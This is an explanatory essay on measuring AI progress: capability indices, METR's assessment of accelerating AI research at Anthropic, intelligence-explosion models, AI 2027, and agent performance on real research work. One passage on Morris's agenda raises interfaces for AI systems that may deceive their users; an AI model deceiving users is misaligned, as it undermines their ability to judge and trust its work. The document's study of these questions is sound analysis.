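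The later date, 2027, is still possible. Outsiders would need to know how much compute goes to reinforcement learning to judge the cause as well as the date, and AI companies seldom publish that. A slowdown would affect some products before others. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Designers of coding tools have therefore benefited most from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and would lose the most if that growth ended.

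## Whether progress at Anthropic has sped up

Extrapolation can also underestimate growth. If AI helps to build better AI, capabilities may grow faster than the past trend, and designers who relied on the old doubling time will have planned for AI that is less capable than what arrives. Kurzweil's model included a similar loop, in which engineers used better computers to design the next ones, but AI models now do part of the engineering themselves.

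Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that daily code output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A planner needs to know whether the finished models are improving faster, and measuring that requires a scale that covers several years of models.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

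A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Early models score close to zero on it, and a few years later every good model scores close to 100%. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to join many benchmarks together. The index gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

METR's success curve has the same form, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

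On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an index of 130 would score 27% and a model with an index of 150 would score 73%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 110 and the same slope, they would score 88% and 98%. The easier benchmark hardly separates the two models, although they are still 20 points apart on the index.

The equation doesn't determine the size of a point, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would give the same predicted scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A straight line on the index therefore means that models gain the same number of points each year, which may or may not be a steady gain in anything a designer cares about.

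A straight line on the index would mean exponential growth in METR's time horizon if each doubling of the horizon added the same number of index points, but the method does not guarantee this. By Anthropic's figures, the index rose 15.5 points from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o1, while the horizon went from about 9 minutes to 39, or about seven points per doubling. From o1 to o3, the index rose 6.5 points and the horizon reached 92 minutes, or about five points per doubling. METR's error bars are wide enough to explain much of the difference.

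Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best models gained about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 a year after that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The acceleration came from a new way of training models, at a time when AI could do little research of its own.

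### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR looked for a second acceleration, this time at Anthropic alone. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company between mid-August and late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

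Outsiders can check only part of the result. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

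The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes some models it has not released. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
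| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The forum user dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the best models across all companies.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its scores understate its models' abilities. A planner whose product could run on any company's models should probably give the lower figure more weight.

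It is also uncertain whether the rise is a single jump or a lasting increase in pace. A single jump would raise every later forecast by the same number of points, whereas a steeper slope would add more points every year. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this model was larger than the usual trend would have allowed, so growth might slow again afterwards. It also notes that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

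METR's data on unreleased models count against a jump with no change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that such a jump was a defensible reading of the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. The choice between these curves depends on a handful of models, and some appear to be versions of the same model.

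News reports left out most of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's estimate covers benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how these scores relate to wider real-world ability.

Anthropic's own statements in mid-2026 had been more cautious. Benzinga (2026) reported that, according to the company's August Risk Report, AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low,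 but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

The difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97 is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

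### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

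Doubling overall progress would require a much larger boost to the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from overall progress to the boost required. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half the growth in capabilities. If compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
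- Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain in algorithms takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour every month. She puts the boost now needed at perhaps tenfold.

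Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which agrees surprisingly well. But a boost that large is hard to believe. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold boost would be as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, the post's author, considered a fourfold boost very unlikely at the time.

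METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment that offers firmer evidence, though on a narrower question. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models a few months apart, but the experiment was a pilot with one well-specified task, and it did not compare either model with working unaided.

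Karthik Tadepalli disputes AI's share of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a formula that Greenblatt had used:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 · K^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is the compute used for research experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from K. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will also fund more experiments, because the researchers will have more ideas worth testing.

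Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive. With research compute (K) unchanged, progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. Quadrupling K as well multiplies progress by another 4^0.45, or 1.9, for a total of four. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of the gain and compute 45%. This split is the same whenever labour productivity and compute rise by the same factor. Applying it to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for everything else.

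The weak point is the claim that research compute rose that much, which Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives without giving a figure. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports his answer to the objection that extra chips may get more expensive as the company takes them from training or from customers. If compute rises by a factor of 2^f whenever labour doubles, labour's share of their joint effect is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45f).

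| When labour doubles, research compute | Labour's share of the joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 55% | 44% |
| Rises 1.4-fold | 71% | 57% |
| Rises 1.2-fold | 80% or a little more | about 65% |
| Stays the same | 100% | 80% |

Tadepalli calculates that labour's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. He also thinks a company that watches its compute as closely as Anthropic does would not have spent a year making less than a third of the best adjustment. The interviews partly support him. One researcher told METR that people were now limited by ideas and compute instead of code, and another described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked.

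Part of the disagreement is about how much to credit to AI. If Anthropic paid for the extra experiments because AI had made them worthwhile, METR could fairly credit AI with the result, and Barlark says Tadepalli thinks METR may have done so. The distinction between AI and compute still matters for planning, because the company has to keep paying for the compute. If nearly half of the effect depends on buying chips, a shortage of chips or money would slow research as well as training.

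Tadepalli's account also makes the acceleration easier to believe. Under the formula, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if research compute rises with it. In that case, Anthropic could have doubled its overall pace without anyone working ten times as fast.

### Faster than exponential, but finite

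If the slope did change once, Anthropic moved from one roughly exponential trend to a steeper one. Growth would be super-exponential only if the doubling time kept shrinking. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that even super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in a finite time, though forecasters often assume it does.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most models of the feedback loop use. If A is the capability of AI, its growth per unit of time is

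dA/dt = k · A^r

With r equal to 1, growth is exponential. With any r above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. This equation therefore has no room for growth that is faster than exponential but always finite. Ord points out that other equations do, for example

dA/dt = A · ln A

The solution to dA/dt = A · ln A is a double exponential, A0 raised to the power e^t. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but A is finite at every date. For growth dA/dt = f(A), the time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from today's A to infinity, which is finite if f(A) is A squared but infinite if f(A) is A · ln A.

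The table compares three curves that start at the same level and with the same growth rate. If that rate stayed constant, A would grow by a factor of 2.7 in a year.

| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Singular (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Infinite |
| 2 | 7.4 | about 600 | |
| 3 | 20 | about 190 million | |

After six months the two faster curves differ by about 5%, which is too little for anyone measuring AI to tell them apart. Ord doesn't expect a real quantity to reach infinity. A model with a singularity may describe part of the growth well but fail before the critical date.

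Ord judges whether real growth could be singular by looking at the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the successive gains are 2-fold, 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold. After a year, A has grown 1,024-fold. This growth is super-exponential, but A is still finite after any number of generations. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, but training and testing a model takes time.

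Whether each doubling takes less time than the last depends on whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of computers stayed fixed. Better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers, which would improve the software further. But each improvement would also use up an easy idea, making the next improvement harder to find.

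Ord writes models of this kind as

dA/dt = c · A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is now the efficiency of the software and c depends on the fixed amount of compute. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and is at most 1 because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

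In Tadepalli's formula, a modest change in β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, can turn explosive growth into a slowdown. If λ, the exponent for labour, is 0.55 and the first doubling takes six months, then with a β of 0.4 each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after about five years. With a β of 0.7, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last, and progress slows.

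Forethought compares the past growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort to estimate whether feedback would outweigh diminishing returns. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, roughly midway between an estimate of eight months for training them and one of under four months for running them. The number of researchers probably grew more slowly, so the feedback would probably be stronger. However, the shorter estimate includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, and the longer one is very uncertain.

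Compute was also growing during the period the historical record covers, so some of the gain that Forethought credits to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Forethought treats fixed compute and months-long training runs as the two main obstacles to an explosion. It argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments and training need. That would shorten the generation time, but Ord's argument still applies if some part of the loop can't be shortened below some minimum time.

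After METR's assessment, Tom Davidson, who has worked on these models at Forethought, expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, because rising capability has added far more research labour than he thought it would (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He changed his estimate of an explosion after that point by less. A speed-up of about twofold without faster growth in compute would rule out the strictest view, that a shortage of experiments cancels any gain in labour, but a shortage could still appear later.

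This inference depends on Davidson's premise that labour accelerated and compute did not. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic expanded its experiments along with its labour, so we can't tell from its record what labour would achieve alone. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, enough to spoil a plan based on the old trend.

### Scoring AI 2027

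In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that explicitly assumed doubling times would keep getting shorter. They noted that the length of coding tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people years.

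In March 2025 the best model had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Two years of full-time work is about 16,000 times as long, which takes 14 doublings. If the first takes four months, each later one must take about 15% less time than the one before to fit them all into two years. A forecast that accompanied the scenario used a gentler reduction of 10%. By November 2026 the possible paths had moved far apart:

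| Change in each doubling | 80% horizon in November 2026 | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 4 months |
| 10% shorter | 24 hours | 2 months |
| 15% shorter | 92 hours | 1 month |

The best models reportedly had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. Their 80% horizon was about three to seven hours if the ratio between the two horizons was between those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. METR's update reportedly put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Both figures fit a steady four-month doubling far better than an accelerating one. METR estimates the doubling time from more than one year of models, so the estimate might miss a very recent change, but monthly doublings would have produced much longer horizons by now.

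The scenario was more accurate about the speed of research. In it, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress in late 2026 and triples it in January 2027. Mowshowitz thinks METR's assessment implies that actual progress is several months ahead of that schedule. That judgment depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, METR's 80% means that AI made them improve about 2.4 times as fast and Tadepalli's 44% means about 1.8 times, on either side of the scenario's factor of two.

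The scenario's task lengths look worse when the tasks come from real research instead of benchmarks. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their internal work.

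## How AI agents do on real research work

The comparison between AI 2027 and real research relies on OpenAI's and Google's records of their staff's work with AI agents. METR's tasks come with full instructions, but a researcher at an AI company gives an agent whatever needs doing that day and may leave out background that a colleague would know. If agents do much worse on this kind of work, a designer who plans from the benchmark trend will overestimate what users can do with agents.

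### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

OpenAI published its latest figures in *Research acceleration* on November 18, 2026, having explained its method in a September post with the same main title. The data come from coding-agent sessions across its research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped tasks by its estimate of how long they would take a person, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks.

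OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly distort the success rate. For example, if the classifier couldn't judge 30 of 100 sessions and counted 32 of the other 70 as successes, the published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The uncertain sessions probably include much of the work that is hardest to check.

For the November figures OpenAI used an updated version of the method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

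| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast, but it is still low compared with the benchmark. METR's success curve predicts that a model with a 40-hour time horizon will succeed on 80% to 90% of tasks of about three hours, depending on the curve's slope. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Some of the work probably went to models weaker than the best available, which would explain part of the difference.

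OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure capability alone. This effect could be large, because success rates differed widely between kinds of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). If researchers had delegated only inference and serving tasks in March, and monitoring tasks had made up 39% of the total by October, the average would have risen from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

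A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI did see a change in this direction. In September it reported that monitoring runs and technical help had grown notably as a share of its agents' output since January. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the success rate. The two changes may roughly cancel out, but the published data aren't enough to tell.

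Agents were more useful than their unassisted success rates suggest. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed over twice as many of these tasks in total as they did without help. In the same post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unassisted success rate on tasks of less than a day, because an intern can ask for help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

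The improvement came with much heavier use. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. OpenAI says this increase may reflect more activity, more expensive models, or changes in how the agents behave. A design team with an ordinary budget may therefore not get the same results from the same models.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

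Naam, a technology writer, argues that the time horizon of AI agents on real work is tens of times shorter than benchmarks imply and is growing much more slowly. He compares horizons at 80% success. His benchmark horizons come from AI 2027 and from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, which he converts into METR time horizons.

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's real-work horizon | Multiple of Google's |
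|---|---|---|
| Index score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027 | 111 | 114 |
| Best index score on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The horizons themselves can be calculated from the last row. Naam puts the best model's converted horizon at 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Dividing that by 133 gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about nine minutes for Google, whose data come from its documentation of Gemini 4 Argon. Agents at both companies therefore reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about ten minutes.

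OpenAI's success rates provide a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Take 2.8 hours as the typical length in the first group of tasks and 5.7 hours in the second. The curves through the published rates then give:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
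| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's estimate of 12. The table also supports slow growth in the 80% horizon, but not in the 50% horizon, which doubled every five months, faster than METR's original estimate of seven. Taken literally, these figures mean that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

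The 80% row is very sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those tested. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and at 37% it would have been less than ten minutes. In both cases, the 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. Naam measured growth between June and October, an even shorter period, so his evidence on growth is weaker than his evidence on the level.

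For planning, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. The benchmark horizon of 40 hours is 18 times the real-work horizon of 2.2 hours, or about 4.2 doublings. If both doubled every five months, the real-work horizon would stay 21 months behind the benchmark horizon, and a designer could add that delay to the plan. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every five, the ratio between them nearly doubles each year and the delay keeps getting longer.

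### Three objections

Naam's post responds to three objections, the first of which is to his choice of index. The conversion from index points to hours is uncertain, because a doubling of the horizon added about seven points in one period and five in another. A gain of 20 points would mean a horizon about seven times longer at the first rate and 16 times longer at the second. Gregory Lewis's more basic criticism, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), is that benchmarks may show which of two models is better but not by how much, since a small difference in score can reflect a huge difference in ability or hardly any.

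This objection considerably weakens the largest ratios. METR's own tests suggest that the best models of November had an 80% horizon of about three to seven hours, far below the 26.7 hours that Naam derives for September. Three to seven hours is 15 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. Ratios based on such a short horizon also shouldn't be taken too literally, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. If the same holds for real work, a small gain in ability could lengthen a 12-minute horizon to half an hour.

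The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. This weakens the ratio of 133, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. But when Naam compares models from the same company, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times the real-work horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, and a lead for Anthropic can't explain those gaps.

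Anthropic's agents might do better on real work, but the company has not published comparable data, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Naam calls on the company to be as open as OpenAI, which would be the simplest way to settle this objection.

The third objection concerns impossible tasks. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that never could. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because METR checks them and people have completed most of them. If a share q of real tasks is impossible, the success curve becomes

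p = (1 − q) / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is now the 50% horizon on the tasks that can be done. However short the tasks are, success can never exceed 1 − q. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon at all, even for a perfect agent.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on the rest, October | 80% horizon on the rest, October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
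| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

This is the best of the three objections because it also applies to the matched ratios, but it can't explain the whole gap. Agents succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those were impossible, although the share may be higher for other kinds of work. If 20% were impossible, the benchmark's 50% horizon would still be about ten times as long as the real one. Even the 2.3-fold error in METR's horizons that ErnestScribbler considered would leave a ratio of about four.

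Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents do unaided at these companies. The overstatement is more likely to be a factor of about 10 or 20 than over 100, at least at a 50% success rate.

### The trial that found a slowdown

OpenAI's records can't show how much faster researchers work with agents, because nobody did the same work without them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Joel Becker and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that METR ran on that question in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

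In one study, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. The result surprised many people because models were already doing well on coding benchmarks. The developers knew their projects thoroughly and had high standards, so they spent time checking and correcting what the AI wrote.

The 19% figure is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that a follow-up found evidence of a material speed-up with newer models. It adds that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggested, because some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks, expecting AI to speed up the work and not wanting to do it by hand.

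For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the others. AI then saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer keeps three of the five faster tasks out of the study, the measured saving is only 14%. Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task no longer showed how much they were getting done. METR concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

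The developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed, which is still a reason for caution about how developers rate their tools. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and the developers in METR's trial would probably also have highly valued the tools that were slowing them down. OpenAI's researchers have far better tools, but their answers are a better measure of how much they like the agents than of how much the agents help.

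### Work that no program can score

Most of the work in OpenAI's figures has a result that someone can determine fairly soon. METR also wanted to know how models handle tasks that call for judgement, which Kinniment and colleagues covered in its November 2026 update. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI models, and METR's researchers judged that none of the tests would be useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that was also among the five tasks METR (2026) used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

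Models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Nobody knows how far apart these grades are, so they show the direction of progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

METR's tests of individual models show a similar difference between carrying out a task and deciding what matters in it. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still thought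 it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

METR reported in March 2026 that software project maintainers would not accept many of the AI-written code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. Even when tests show that a change works, a person has to judge whether it belongs in the project.

One reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning depends on judging every attempt a model makes. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth choosing, and that gives the developer only one result to learn from. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can score, so people measure models' progress on the kind of work that models practise most.

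In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the models' results.

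There is good evidence that the chasm exists, but less that it is growing. Models went from clearly below METR's bar to just above it in a year, which may be as large an advance as the increase in their time horizon over the same period. The two measures have no common unit, so nobody can say which grew faster.

A designer also can't predict how well an agent will do just by asking whether a program could score the result. In OpenAI's data, agents did worst at writing inference code, which engineers can test by running it, and best at watching training runs, which takes some judgement.

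### Design research and slow feedback

Design research is more like METR's judgement tasks than its software tasks. A program can check whether a prototype runs, but not whether it answers a worthwhile question or whether people will still want the product after a month. To find out, researchers have to let people use it over time. At Xerox PARC, the most important results came from years of daily use, and Alan Kay learned how hard programming was for beginners only by teaching them.

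Agents can still speed up part of this work. Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from adding processors to a computer, also applies to projects. Suppose a study takes 12 weeks, three to build a prototype and nine to recruit people, watch them use it and interpret the results. If agents build the prototype ten times as fast, the study still takes 9.3 weeks, which is only 1.3 times as fast overall. Even instant building would save only three weeks.

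Researchers could use the time they save to build several prototypes and test them side by side, which might teach them more than finishing early. But somebody would still have to choose what to build, and OpenAI's researchers seldom leave such decisions to agents. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the company's research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

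## Designing for AI models that do not exist yet

If people still have to choose what to build, they also have to choose which AI models to build it for. Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs research on human-AI interaction at Google DeepMind, wants her field to prepare for models that match people at most mental work. Product teams that reason similarly plan for a much nearer future, usually three to six months ahead.

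### Morris's research agenda

*HCI for AGI* (Morris, 2025) sets out a programme for human-computer interaction as AI approaches "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Because people use that term in many ways, Morris and colleagues (2023) had proposed grading AI by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Their "Expert" level requires an AI to outperform 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

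The agenda covers interaction techniques, interface designs, physical form factors, design methods, evaluation methods, benchmarks and ways of collecting data. Morris's talk abstract *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?* raises some of the questions behind the list, including how designers can prototype experiences at the limits of their own imagination and what an interface should look like if the system behind it may deceive the user. Morris also expects a wider "gulf of evaluation", the gap between what a system shows people and what they need to know to judge its work. An AI might reach its answer by methods unlike human thinking or too complex for one person to follow.

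Morris was once sceptical about AGI and now expects it within a decade, but most of her questions don't depend on that date. People already have trouble checking AI's answers, so research on the problem would be useful even if AGI took 30 years. Research on the high-bandwidth neural interfaces she suggests, which would connect computers to the brain, is much less certain to be useful.

In January, Morris (2026) described the same seven areas as ways to "facilitate progress toward and adoption of advanced AI". This fits her argument that human-computer interaction must not become a "second class citizen" to AI research. But researchers whose job is to speed up adoption may find it harder to ask whether people should adopt a product at all. Graduate students at the University of Waterloo seem less sure of the field's direction. They organised a workshop, *What is (H)CI* (2026), to examine what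 part people still play in this research and to imagine its future.

### Teams that built for the next model

StackBlitz had spent seven years on a programming environment that runs in a web browser, but few developers would pay for it. In early 2024 its chief executive, Eric Simons, tried to build a tool that would write whole web applications on request. He told Latent Space that the best models of the time couldn't write good enough code, so he put the prototype aside. According to Growth Unhinged's *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months*, Simons got access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, found it far better at coding, and returned to the prototype by July 1. The product, Bolt.new, was ready three months later and reached $40 million in annual recurring revenue within five months.

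Simons didn't need a forecast because his prototype had failed for a known reason, so he could try it again when a better model arrived.

Boris Cherny relied on a forecast when he designed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (transcripts-wiki) recounts that the tool suited few users in its first months because the model wasn't capable enough, and that Cherny was designing for a later one. After the public release, each new model improved the tool and brought in more users, according to *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (Station F). In *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* (Versolexis), he advises founders to build for the model that will exist in six months and to look for tasks that today's model does badly. By June 2026, Cherny had written no code by hand for about eight months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*).

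Ramp, a financial software company, applies the same idea to the agents its staff use. Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, says in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that the company tries to build for what will come in three to six months, because a product aimed at today's models may be out of date when it ships. His engineers kept writing "scaffolding", code that makes up for a model's weaknesses, and removing it when the next model no longer needed it. They now write less of it and give the model more tools and information instead. Sengottuvelu admits this has a limit, since a company whose product doesn't work today will go out of business.

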